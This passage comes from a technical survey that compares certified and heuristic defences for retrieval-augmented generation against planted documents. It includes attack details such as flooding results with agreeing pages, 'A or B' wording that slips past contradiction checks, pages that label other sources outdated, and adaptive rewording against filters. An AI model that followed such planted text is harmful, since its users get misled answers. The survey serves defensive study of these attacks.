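3. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least t = min(αn, β). For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3.
4. The model answers the question again from these keywords alone, without seeing any passage.

Suppose that six honest passages name Everest, one names K2, two are irrelevant, and a planted one names Fuji. Eight groups produce an answer, so t is 1.6. Everest stays, while K2 and Fuji drop out with a count of 1 each. The attacker could do slightly better by naming K2 instead of Fuji, which would raise K2's count to 2 and keep it in. But no single planted passage can remove Everest or add a name that no honest answer contained, so the final prompt contains either Everest alone or Everest and K2, leaving aside incidental words.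 To certify this question, the researchers run the model on both prompts and take the worse result.

The general procedure works the same way. It sorts the keywords from the honest answers into those that always survive, those that never do, and those whose survival the attacker can decide. It then runs the model on every combination of keywords from the third group. If that group has more than about 15 keywords, there are too many combinations, and the procedure scores the question zero.

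The other solution works while the model is writing. For each next token, the system adds up the probabilities that the separate groups assign to it. If the leading token is ahead of the runner-up by more than a margin η, the system uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token that the model would have produced without any passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so k′ planted passages can add at most k′ to a rival's total. If A and B are the two highest totals among the honest passages, the leading token is therefore safe whenever

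A − B > η + k′.

Xiang and colleagues set η to 0 for short answers and to 1 or 4 for long ones. The higher values make the system fall back more often on what the model would have written without the retrieved passages.

### What 38% certified accuracy means

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that a system provably answers correctly no matter what the attacker injects within the limit. RobustRAG's best-known result is 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. Both figures are for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, using the keyword method on 100 questions with ten Google results each. The attacker may know everything about the system but can inject only one passage. Ordinary RAG scored 69% without an attack and has no certified accuracy.

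Across two small models and both methods, certified accuracy ranged from 31% to 38% on RealtimeQA and from 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. Mistral's certified accuracy on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA was 71%. Its clean accuracy on the ordinary version was also 71%, so the two results are easy to confuse.

The 38% is a lower bound. When Xiang and colleagues ran two real attacks on the same set-up, accuracy stayed at 72%, so the worst-case accuracy lies between 38% and 72%. Larger groups raise clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy, because one planted passage then spoils more of the evidence. With five of ten passages corrupted, certified accuracy is zero.

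Computing the certificate requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest. It can therefore grade a method on a benchmark, but it can't be used in a deployed system to check whether a user's question is among the 38%. The scoring also counts a reply as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so the guarantee allows replies that include a wrong answer too, such as "Everest or K2".

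The keyword method is also weak when few passages are useful. If five or fewer groups produce an answer, t is at most 1, and a single planted passage is enough to put an attacker's word into the final prompt. A valid certificate should count such questions as failures unless the model is proven to withstand any added word. The published pseudocode tests only words from the honest answers, so it needs an extra check for this case.

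For long answers, there were sometimes so many possible replies that Xiang and colleagues scored only a random sample of 100. Those results are estimates, not strict lower bounds.

### Selecting the largest consistent set

Keywords lose much of the content of a long answer. Some of the same researchers tried to fix this in a later system, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. The model then reads those documents in full.

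1. The model answers the question from each document separately. The system drops documents that yield "I don't know".
2. A smaller model, trained to recognize contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system draws a graph in which each document is a node and each contradiction is a line between two nodes.
4. It finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them, known as a maximum independent set. If several sets tie, it compares their lists of search ranks and takes the one that comes first in order, so a set containing the top result beats one that doesn't.
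5. The model answers the question from the documents in that set.

If three documents name Everest and two name Fuji, the system keeps the three that name Everest. If two documents name each mountain, it keeps the pair that includes the top-ranked document.

Suppose the contradiction test is perfect, all honest documents agree, and every injected document contradicts every honest one. Suppose also that k′ of the k documents are injected, and that k′ is less than half of k. The honest documents then form a consistent set of size k − k′. A consistent set that includes an injected document can't include an honest one, so it has at most k′ members. The honest documents are therefore the largest consistent set, and the system selects exactly those.

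Theorem 1 in the paper allows for errors. Let m = k − k′ be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the test wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and an injected answer. The theorem requires k′ ≤ k/5 and, for some constants c between 0 and ½ and d between 0 and 1,

ε₁ < c/m and ε₂ < ((1 − c)m − 1) / ((1 + d) × 2.718 × m).

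The chance that an injected document enters the selected set then shrinks exponentially as k grows, once k is large enough.

These limits are demanding. With ten documents, two of them injected, and c = ¼, the test may raise false alarms on at most 3.1% of honest pairs and miss at most about 23% of real contradictions. With fifty documents, ten of them injected, the limit on false alarms falls to 0.6%. The theorem requires many documents, but the test must be more accurate as their number grows. The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues used scores about 91% on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Comparing two short answers may be easier than those benchmarks, but these scores don't suggest a false-alarm rate below 1%.

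For small sets of documents, Shen and colleagues simulated random graphs with a 5% false-alarm rate. In nearly all cases, the selected set contained no injected documents when up to about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were injected.

Both the proof and the simulation treat the test's errors as independent. An attacker can break this assumption by finding wording that the test misses, because the same wording works against every honest answer at once. Shen and colleagues tried this with a planted instruction to answer "A or B", where A is the right answer and B the attacker's. The test rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting A. When the planted document ranked first of fifty, it entered the final set on 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4% with an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when it read the documents together.

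The 61.4% is surprising. For sets this large, the system draws twenty random pairs of documents, favoring higher ranks, and applies the selection to the twenty answers. In a worked example, Shen and colleagues calculate at least a 97.9% probability that the answer is robust when injected documents hold 10% of the sampling weight. The planted document, ranked first in their experiment, held almost exactly 10%, yet the attack usually succeeded. The calculation assumes that the selection step works whenever most samples are clean. In practice, many clean samples probably contained no answer and dropped out, so samples with the planted document made up a larger share of the rest.

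### ReliabilityRAG's experiments

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contains a planted false claim. Results for the first two tests are percentages of correct answers, and a GPT-4o judge scored the biographies out of 100.

| Test | System | No attack | False claim at rank 1 | False claim at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Ordinary RAG | 77.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
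| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG (keywords) | 71.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Biographies | Ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG (keywords) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
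| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

ReliabilityRAG's clearest advantage is on long answers, where RobustRAG loses about 20 points even without an attack. ReliabilityRAG is weaker when the planted document ranks first. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 71.0% with the false claim at rank 10 to 60.4% with it at rank 1. In the fifty-document version with Mistral-7B, planted instructions succeeded on about 22% of RealtimeQA questions when placed at rank 1 and 1% when placed at rank 50. RobustRAG did better than ReliabilityRAG against the attack from rank 1.

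Search rank is a reasonable sign of reliability if the search engine's developers have spent years improving how it demotes spam, but not if the system ranks texts only by similarity to the question.

Another test by Shen and colleagues suggests that some of the benefit depends little on the theorem. They reversed each result of the contradiction test with a probability of 50%. This makes the graph random, but a random selection of documents still leaves out the planted one some of the time. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy under planted instructions was still 51% to 55%, compared with 49% for ordinary RAG when the attack was at rank 1 and 12% when it was at rank 10.

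### The link to belief merging

ReliabilityRAG's selection step is very close to a merging rule that logicians had studied for decades. The C4 operator pools statements and keeps the largest consistent subsets. To apply it to whole documents, treat each document's answer yᵢ as a single statement, and let μ be the constraint that only one mountain is the highest. C4 finds every largest set S whose answers are consistent with one another and with μ. It then returns

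Δμ(E) = the disjunction, over all such S, of (μ and every yᵢ in S).

In other words, at least one of the largest sets is right. ReliabilityRAG also looks for a largest set without contradictions. If every document names exactly one mountain and the contradiction test is perfect, a set is consistent exactly when all its documents name the same mountain. Both methods then find the same largest sets and in effect pick the most common answer.

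One of the two main differences between ReliabilityRAG and C4 is that ReliabilityRAG checks pages for consistency only in pairs. Suppose one page reports that either Jassy or Garman runs Amazon Web Services, another that Jassy doesn't, and a third that Garman doesn't. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. ReliabilityRAG would keep all three pages, while C4 would keep at most two of them together.

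When several sets tie, ReliabilityRAG also chooses one, whereas C4 returns the disjunction of them all. With two pages for Everest and two for Fuji, C4 leaves both answers open, while ReliabilityRAG follows the top-ranked page. This breaks the postulate that an operator should favor neither of two conflicting sources (IC4). The choice is deliberate, because ReliabilityRAG is designed to favor higher-ranked documents, but it also lets an attacker who reaches rank 1 determine the answer with only a tie.

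Because of this connection, results about C4 also apply to questions with a single answer. When applied to whole documents, C4 is the same operator as the drastic distance with the sum. This operator is strategy-proof against a source that submits one document, but enough copies of a document can change its result. If three honest documents support Everest, four injected documents supporting Fuji make ReliabilityRAG answer Fuji, or three if one of them ranks first.

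In merging, someone writes down the constraint μ. ReliabilityRAG instead relies on the contradiction model to apply the constraint, for example that there is only one highest mountain. If a question has several right answers, such as which films someone directed, the model could classify honest documents as contradictory because each names a different film.

### Proofs about documents instead of answers

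RAGSentinel, which Quan and colleagues published in August 2026, filters documents without having a language model answer from each one. A separate, smaller model called an encoder converts the question into a list of numbers, and the question combined with each document into another. The difference between the two lists is that document's shift. The method subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, from each document's shift and looks for documents whose shifts are far from the rest. The answering model receives only the documents nearest the consensus, at most half of the total.

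The theorem guarantees that the selected half contains no planted documents if three assumptions hold and the distances satisfy certain inequalities. The assumptions are that planted documents are a minority, that the honest documents' shifts are close together, and that every planted document's shift is well separated from every honest one's. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will be separated from the honest ones in this way. The proof also does not cover what the answering model does with the documents it receives.

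With one planted document among ten, one of the theorem's inequalities can hold only if the encoder represents the honest documents almost identically. Because the method subtracts the average, the remaining shifts add up to zero, and the average of the nine honest shifts is exactly one ninth as long as the planted shift. The theorem requires the length of this average to be more than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two honest shifts, so the planted shift must be more than 9 × 1.25 = 11.25 times that distance.

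The method still works fairly well in experiments, even though the proof's conditions probably often don't hold in them. With one planted document among ten, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions across three small models and three datasets. Accuracy without an attack fell by 0 to 15 percentage points, with the largest drop, from 76% to 61%, for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. With four planted documents, still a minority, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

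Quan and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't query the encoder. When they tested attackers who knew the whole method but lacked this access, attack success rose only slightly. But anyone can download the default encoder, BGE-M3, so an attacker could test planted texts against it before publishing them.

A month earlier, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, had proved a bound on how far planted texts can move a numerical summary of the evidence. Their system takes every combination of three texts from the eight it retrieves, represents each as a point, and finds the smallest ball that covers more than half of the points. It then averages the three texts in the combination at the center of that ball.

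This needs more than half of the combinations to be free of planted texts:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n),

where K is the number of texts, ε the number planted, n the size of each combination, and C(K, n) the number of ways to choose n texts from K. With one planted text among eight, 35 of the 56 combinations are clean. With two, only 20 are, and the guarantee no longer applies. A quarter of the texts is therefore already too many.

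The bound is also too loose to determine the answer. Tan and colleagues measure movement as an angle, and two summaries at a right angle (about 1.57 radians) have nothing in common by this measure. With Vicuna-7B, the certified bounds under attack ranged from 1.73 to 2.34 radians. Even so, measured attack success rates for that model were 4% or less. With Mistral-7B, they were 2% or less when four of twenty texts were planted and the system combined five texts at a time, although only 28% of those combinations contained no planted text. The method evidently works in cases that its proof doesn't cover. Tan and colleagues state in the main text that the method doesn't need planted and honest texts to be clearly separated, but in an appendix they assume this separation to ensure that the system selects honest ones.

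*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) moves the defence to the retriever. RAGPart divides each document into fragments and averages different combinations of them, so that a few words added to get the document retrieved have less effect. A known guarantee for this kind of voting applies only if the system retrieves a single document, which makes the guarantee much less useful.

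### Do search results meet the assumptions?

The limits on injected documents make sense only if k counts documents that help answer the question. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 26% of their Google results for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. At those rates, ten documents would include two or three useful ones, although some others may give the answer in different words. Theorem 1 requires at least four honest documents for every injected one, so a single injected document would often exceed the limit.

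To test heavier attacks, Shen and colleagues replaced the unhelpful documents with paraphrases of the helpful ones. With four of ten documents attacked, ReliabilityRAG scored about 52% on RealtimeQA and RobustRAG about 26%. Both defences rely on having many benign documents that agree, which this set-up provides but real search results seldom do.

Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that RobustRAG also needs each honest passage to contain enough information by itself. This matters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Quan and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG, with one planted passage among ten, succeeded against RobustRAG on 23% to 34% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 6% to 18% on Natural Questions. RobustRAG's clean accuracy on HotpotQA was 55% to 57%, compared with 71% to 76% for ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones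 and answering each separately.

None of these certificates covers attacks beyond the stated limit. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), whose experiments include ten planted passages for every genuine one, reports attack success rates of 73% to 80% against RobustRAG.

A defence can fail even when planted documents are in the minority if the model reads all the documents together. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested an uncertified defence in which three models from different companies read the same documents and vote. They predicted that it would work until half of the documents were planted, but the measured limits on three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. Agreement between the models reached 0.96 while the attack was succeeding almost every time, because the same planted text had misled all three. They conclude that independence comes from isolating the documents,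 as RobustRAG does, rather than from using different models.

ReliabilityRAG loses some of this isolation at the end, when the model reads the selected documents together. A planted page that gets through the filter can then contain text calling the others outdated. RobustRAG never puts passages from different groups in the same prompt.

The assumption that honest documents agree fails when some of them are out of date. Suppose a search returns nine old pages naming Jassy and one new page naming Garman. RobustRAG drops Garman because only one answer contains the name. ReliabilityRAG keeps the nine pages that agree. RAGSentinel would probably treat the new page as an outlier, since its theorem describes one document far from a close group. Each method would work as intended and return an outdated answer. The certificates don't rule this out, because they guarantee the right answer only when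 the honest documents already support it.

### The knowledge that RobustRAG sets aside

Xiang and colleagues treat the model's prior knowledge as unavailable or unreliable, reasoning that a system with reliable knowledge wouldn't need to retrieve anything. This makes sense for current events. Without documents, Mistral-7B answered only 8% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly.

On Natural Questions, however, the same model scored 30% without documents. A system that never reads documents has a certified accuracy of 30% too, no matter how many an attacker injects. RobustRAG with Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 26% or 29%, depending on the method, against a single injected passage. It was far more accurate without an attack, at 61% or 62%, but its worst-case guarantee was slightly lower than the accuracy from ignoring the documents.

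RobustRAG's answers can also depend on the model's own knowledge. When no token has a clear lead, the writing-stage method uses the token the model would produce without documents. In the keyword method, a model that sees both "Everest" and "K2" in the final prompt may use what it already knows to choose between them. The certificate remains valid because the certification procedure runs the same model, but it doesn't show how much of the protection came from the passages.

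Defences that ignore the model's prior knowledge also tolerate fewer injected documents than they could. If one honest page names Everest and two planted pages name Fuji, no method that only compares documents can recover the right answer, even when the model is certain of it. In a vote between separate answers, a designer could count the model's closed-book answer as one more vote. No planted passage can change that answer, so the certificate would still hold, though as usual the extra vote would count against genuine updates.

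## Do practical defences make good use of the model's own knowledge?

Defences without a proof can use the model's own knowledge in any way that works. Researchers have tried subtracting it from the answer, adding it to the evidence and using it to screen documents. Other defences ignore it and look for traces of an attack. Most of these methods do well against the attacks they were built for. It is harder to tell what harm they do, because that requires separate accuracy scores for when documents are correct, when they are under attack, and when a document correctly contradicts what the model learned. A defence can improve its accuracy under attack just by ignoring documents, and only a test on updated facts would reveal the errors this causes.

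### Adjusting the probability of each word

For every possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit, which a function called softmax converts into a probability. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which computes these scores both with the document c in view and with only the question x. It then picks the next token y from

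softmax[(1 + α) × logit(y | c, x) − α × logit(y | x)].

α sets how strongly CAD subtracts the model's own preference, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. CAD was meant to overcome outdated knowledge. In one example, a LLaMA model's prompt stated that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answered that Argentina had won twice.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the document is right. Suppose a model favors Everest by 19 to 1 without documents, and Fuji by 4 to 1 after reading the planted page. With α = 1, CAD squares the odds for Fuji after reading and divides by the odds for Fuji before reading, which puts Fuji ahead by 304 to 1. If the model had started with no preference and ended at the same 4 to 1, CAD would have put Fuji ahead by only 16 to 1. For the same odds after reading, CAD favors Fuji more when the model favored Everest more strongly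 beforehand.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD partly on passages that Longpre and colleagues had altered, where an answer counts as correct if it gives the false name in the passage. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. This is a gain in faithfulness to the passage, and CAD also improved summaries. But it is a drawback in a system that should give true answers, because the model repeated the false name almost four times as often.

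Some newer methods also aim to make the answer follow the context. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) has this aim, though it adjusts the decoding to the severity of the conflict.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, instead let the adjustment go in either direction. They show that CAD and several similar methods belong to one family,

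q(y) ∝ p_own(y)^(1 − τ) × p_doc(y)^τ,

where p_own is the token's probability without the document and p_doc its probability with it. At τ = 0 the model gives its closed-book answer, at τ = 1 it answers normally with the document in view, and CAD with α = 1 corresponds to τ = 2. Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), sets τ again for each token. If the model's highest probability is larger with the document than without it, τ goes above 1, and otherwise it goes below 1. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the further τ moves.

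In the mountain example, the highest probability is 0.95 without the page and 0.80 with it, so ARR moves back toward the model's own knowledge. If these are the only two possible answers, τ is about 0.52 and ARR favours Everest by 2 to 1. But if the probabilities were the same for Jassy and Garman, ARR would keep Jassy, and if a planted page made the model 96% sure of Fuji, ARR would move toward Fuji.

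To test both directions, Jiang and colleagues asked each model every question in three wordings. They counted a fact as known if the model got all three right and as unknown if it got all three wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Model | Method | Model wrong, document right | Model right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Ordinary decoding | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
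| Llama3-8B | CAD | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama3-8B | ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary decoding | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAD | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

The scores with a wrong document measure retention, which is how often a model keeps a correct closed-book answer when the document contradicts it. ARR improves retention a great deal, but even in its best result the model keeps only a third of those answers. In three of the four models tested, ARR also corrected the model's own errors 2 to 4 percentage points less often than ordinary decoding did.

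CAD scores poorly with correct documents partly because it changes the format of answers. It made Llama3-8B copy whole sentences and made Qwen shorten "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", neither of which is an exact match. On Natural Questions with correct passages, ARR also cut Qwen's score from 60.4% to 48.4%, although it raised Llama3-8B's from 31.6% to 36.4%. ARR needs the model's token probabilities, so it can't work with a commercial model that returns only text.

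### Writing own knowledge down as another source

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's own knowledge would help. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,000 questions with and without ten Google results for each. The two answers conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. In these conflicts, the model's own knowledge was right 47.4% of the time and the retrieved documents 52.6%, so always trusting either source would get about half of them wrong. On the ClashEval figures, the context would have to be right 86% of the time for copying it to match Claude Opus's own judgment, far more often than the documents were right here.

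Their system, Astute RAG, works in three steps:

1. Before seeing any documents, the model writes passages from its own knowledge. The prompt asks for accurate passages and allows the model to write none if it has nothing reliable to add. The default limit is one passage.
2. The model receives these passages together with the retrieved ones, each labeled as internal or external. It groups passages that agree, separates groups that conflict and discards irrelevant material.
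3. It proposes an answer for each group, compares their reliability and picks one.

The model writes the internal passage before it reads any documents, which avoids a problem with asking it what it believes after it has read them. The method also works with any commercial model. When every retrieved passage was unhelpful, it was the only retrieval method tested with Gemini and Claude that did at least as well as using no documents.

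That "worst case" is milder than an attack, because Wang, Wan and colleagues built it from existing passages that didn't help with the question, rather than passages written to defeat the system. When Astute RAG compares groups, the model is supposed to consider how many passages agree and whether different sources confirm each other. An attacker can fake both by flooding the results with planted pages that agree, while the model's own knowledge is by default only one passage of eleven. The model also reads all the passages together, so an attacker can plant a page that describes the internal passage as outdated.

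### Using own knowledge to screen documents

TrustRAG uses the model's own knowledge to help select documents. As Jung and colleagues describe it, the system deletes clusters of suspiciously similar documents and removes those that conflict with what the model knows. The model then combines the remaining evidence with its own knowledge. According to *TrustRAG* (2025), this second stage can limit the damage even if a planted document gets past the first.

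In one set of tests under attack with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RAG answered 1% to 4% of the targeted questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to at least 93%. TrustRAG answered 67% to 87% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 2% to 7%.

But a model that already knows the answers could get good scores while using few documents. Jung and colleagues checked for this with NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that no model could have learned in training. They compared it with HotpotQA, an older test whose answers Llama-3.1-8B often knows.

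| Test | System | Attack | Documents deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | No documents | None | – | 3.3% |
| NeoQA | Ordinary RAG | None | 0% | 29.1% |
| NeoQA | TrustRAG | None | 91.5% | 5.8% |
| NeoQA | TrustRAG | CamoDocs | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| HotpotQA | No documents | None | – | 37.2% |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary RAG | None | 0% | 49.1% |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | None | 12.8% | 43.7% |
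| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | CamoDocs | 25.5% | 33.8% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG deleted nearly everything and lost most of the benefit of retrieval, even without an attack. Accuracy stayed between 4.3% and 12.6% at every setting of the threshold for deleting clusters. On HotpotQA the loss was only 5.4 percentage points. A defence tested only on well-known facts can therefore seem to do little harm when it greatly reduces accuracy on facts the model has never seen.

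The invented events in NeoQA don't contradict the model's own knowledge. The update case could be harder still, because a page that correctly names Garman as the head of Amazon Web Services conflicts with the model's outdated knowledge that Jassy runs it. A filter that removes documents for such conflicts would remove the correct page.

### Questions with several right answers

A system that always picks one answer makes a different kind of error when a question has several right answers, because it leaves some of them out. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, one document may correctly give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for a professor of the same name. A third, false document may give 1998. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 such questions. On average, each question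 has 2.2 right answers and 5.5 documents, about 1.7 of which are false or irrelevant. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the false ones.

MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a summary with an explanation. Each agent then reads the summary and may revise its answer. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. With six documents, this can take 21 calls to the model.

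The table compares the percentages of correct answers on RAMDocs, FaithEval and AmbigDocs. In the part of FaithEval used here, documents contradict one another and only one answer is right. AmbigDocs has questions with several right answers but no planted falsehoods.

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | No documents | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Ordinary RAG | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
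| Llama3.3-70B | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama3.3-70B | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No documents | 31.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG helped on FaithEval, where each question has one right answer, but with GPT-4o-mini it scored 36.5 points below ordinary RAG on AmbigDocs. Its last step picks the most reliable group, which is a mistake if two groups are right about different people. The model's own knowledge doesn't solve this, because a model without documents tends to give only one of the right answers.

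MADAM-RAG did best in every column, but its lead on RAMDocs is only 2 to 3 points for these two models. *TrustRAG* reports higher RAMDocs scores with the same models (39.6% and 37.6%). If the scoring was equally strict, a good result doesn't require debate.

MADAM-RAG also became less accurate as the number of false documents grew. Wang, Prasad and colleagues took 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added as many as three documents supporting a false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both ordinary RAG and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG remained more accurate than either.

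These false documents were ordinary pages with a name replaced, so an attacker could write stronger ones. The agents are isolated only in the first round. After that, each one reads a summary that may include a planted claim and the attacker's explanation of why the other pages are wrong. No agent gives the model's closed-book answer, although a designer could easily add one that never receives a document.

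### Looking for traces of an attack

Some filters make no use of what the model knows and look for patterns that planted texts leave behind. GuardRAG, which Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, designed against flooding, relies on the fact that texts written to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another. It retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity of content. It then scores each group as

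suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × compactness,

where compactness is higher when the documents are more alike. It deletes the group with the highest score, provided that the group has at least three documents.

With GPT-4o and five planted texts per question, attacks on GuardRAG succeeded 0% to 8% of the time on three datasets, compared with 23% to 40% for ordinary RAG and 37% to 46% for ReliabilityRAG. GuardRAG's accuracy was 84% to 88%. With Llama-2-13B and no attack, it answered 90% of the HotpotQA questions correctly.

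ReliabilityRAG, one of the certified defences, keeps the largest set of documents that agree, whereas GuardRAG treats a large group of similar documents as a sign of an attack. Which approach is better depends on whether the group was written by an attacker or by honest sources. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages and no planted ones, GuardRAG deleted more than a third of the honest documents and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. It could also delete reports of a true update, such as the appointment of a new chief executive, if many newspapers rewrite the same press release.

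Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak when the system retrieves only a few poisoned documents. One or two planted pages can't form a group of three, so GuardRAG can't single them out. The filter could even help the attacker by deleting honest pages, for example if three of them paraphrase the same encyclopedia entry on Everest and one planted page names Fuji. This gap is serious because attacks with a single document already work well.

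FilterRAG checks each document separately. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observed that PoisonedRAG's texts contain a high concentration of words from the question and the false answer. FilterRAG first has a small model answer the question from each document. It then counts how often words related to the question or that answer occur in the document, divides by the number of different words in it, and deletes the document if the result is too high. But a short, legitimate page that answers the question directly may also score high, and an attacker can lower the score by adding other text.

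Adaptive attackers, who design their texts around a known defence, do better against filters of this kind:

- Against GuardRAG, Jiao and colleagues first split five planted texts into two groups with different content. The attack success rate was only 6%, and the filter still removed 99% of the planted texts, so the groups were evidently too similar. They then let the attacker write 15 texts and use feedback from the defence to choose the best five. The success rate rose to 23%, and accuracy was 64%.
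- Against TrustRAG, Jung and colleagues replaced words in the harmless parts of their planted texts to make the texts less alike. This raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 11.5% to 28.7%.
- Against the simple filter that had caught the older attacks by their resemblance to the question, CamoDocs still succeeded on 75% to 78% of HotpotQA questions with the three open-weight models.

Checks against the model's own knowledge are harder to evade in this way, since planted documents can't change that knowledge. In the CamoDocs tests on HotpotQA, attacks succeeded against TrustRAG 8.3% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 but 23.9% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini. Jung and colleagues suggest that TrustRAG's knowledge-based filtering works differently with different models. The protection is limited by what the model knows about the subject.

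### Declining to answer when sources disagree

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses disagreement to decide how to answer. A small model reads each document and scores its evidence for every candidate answer. The system converts the scores into a belief in each answer and treats the remainder as ignorance. For example, with two candidates, a document with an evidence score of 8 for Everest gives a belief of 0.8 in Everest and an ignorance of 0.2.

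The system combines documents one after another using a version of Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence. For each step, let K be the total of the products of beliefs in different answers, and h the product of the two amounts of ignorance. The new uncertainty is

U = h + 0.6 × K,

and the rest goes to the answers in proportion to their support. The system answers directly if the final U is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if U is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer if it is higher. With one page for Everest and one for Fuji, each with a belief of 0.8, K is 0.64, h is 0.04 and U is 0.424. The system would report that its sources disagree, which is a sensible reply.

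The order of the documents matters. If three such pages naming Everest come first and two naming Fuji come last, the formulas give Fuji a belief of 0.53 and Everest 0.13, with U at 0.34. The system would answer Fuji without mentioning any disagreement. If the two Fuji pages come first, it answers Everest. Each conflict turns much of the earlier belief into uncertainty, so later documents count for more. An attacker might therefore prefer its pages to rank lower in the search results.

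Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions with unreliable or contradictory documents. Its replies contained unsupported claims 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the best competing system and 68.4% for ordinary RAG. It recognized and explained real disagreements 51.2% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the best competitor. It declined to answer 39.2% of the questions. On ordinary questions from the same benchmark, its accuracy was 53.8%, almost the same as the competitor's 54.1%.

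None of these tests included planted documents, and the system treats every document as equally reliable. It doesn't count the model's own knowledge as evidence, so it can't use the model's certainty about Everest to settle a dispute between two pages. In the example above, a single Fuji page after the three Everest pages would replace a plain answer with a report of disagreement.

### Few tests on updated facts

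Most of these papers justify retrieval by noting that models become outdated, but they rarely measure whether their systems accept updates. Shi and colleagues open with the World Cup example, yet their main conflict test uses false names. Neither Wang, Prasad and colleagues nor Jiao and colleagues report a separate score for updated facts. The question sets that Wang, Wan and colleagues used weren't designed to test updates. Hossain and colleagues used a benchmark that includes changing facts but didn't score these separately.

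The nearest substitute is the test by Jiang and colleagues in which the model is wrong and the document is right. But a model that has firmly memorised the name of last year's chief executive is harder to correct than one that never learned who discovered something, and harder to tell apart from one that is rejecting a planted page.

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does report a score for conflicts over time. Its system classifies disagreements between documents and prefers the most recent source when the cause is time. It answered 72.1% of such questions correctly, in a test set where GPT-4o had inserted the conflicts. The system also compares the model's closed-book answer with its answer after reading the documents, but it follows the documents whenever the two differ. Following the documents suits the page about Garman, but Wang, Li and colleagues didn't test the system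 against an attacker.

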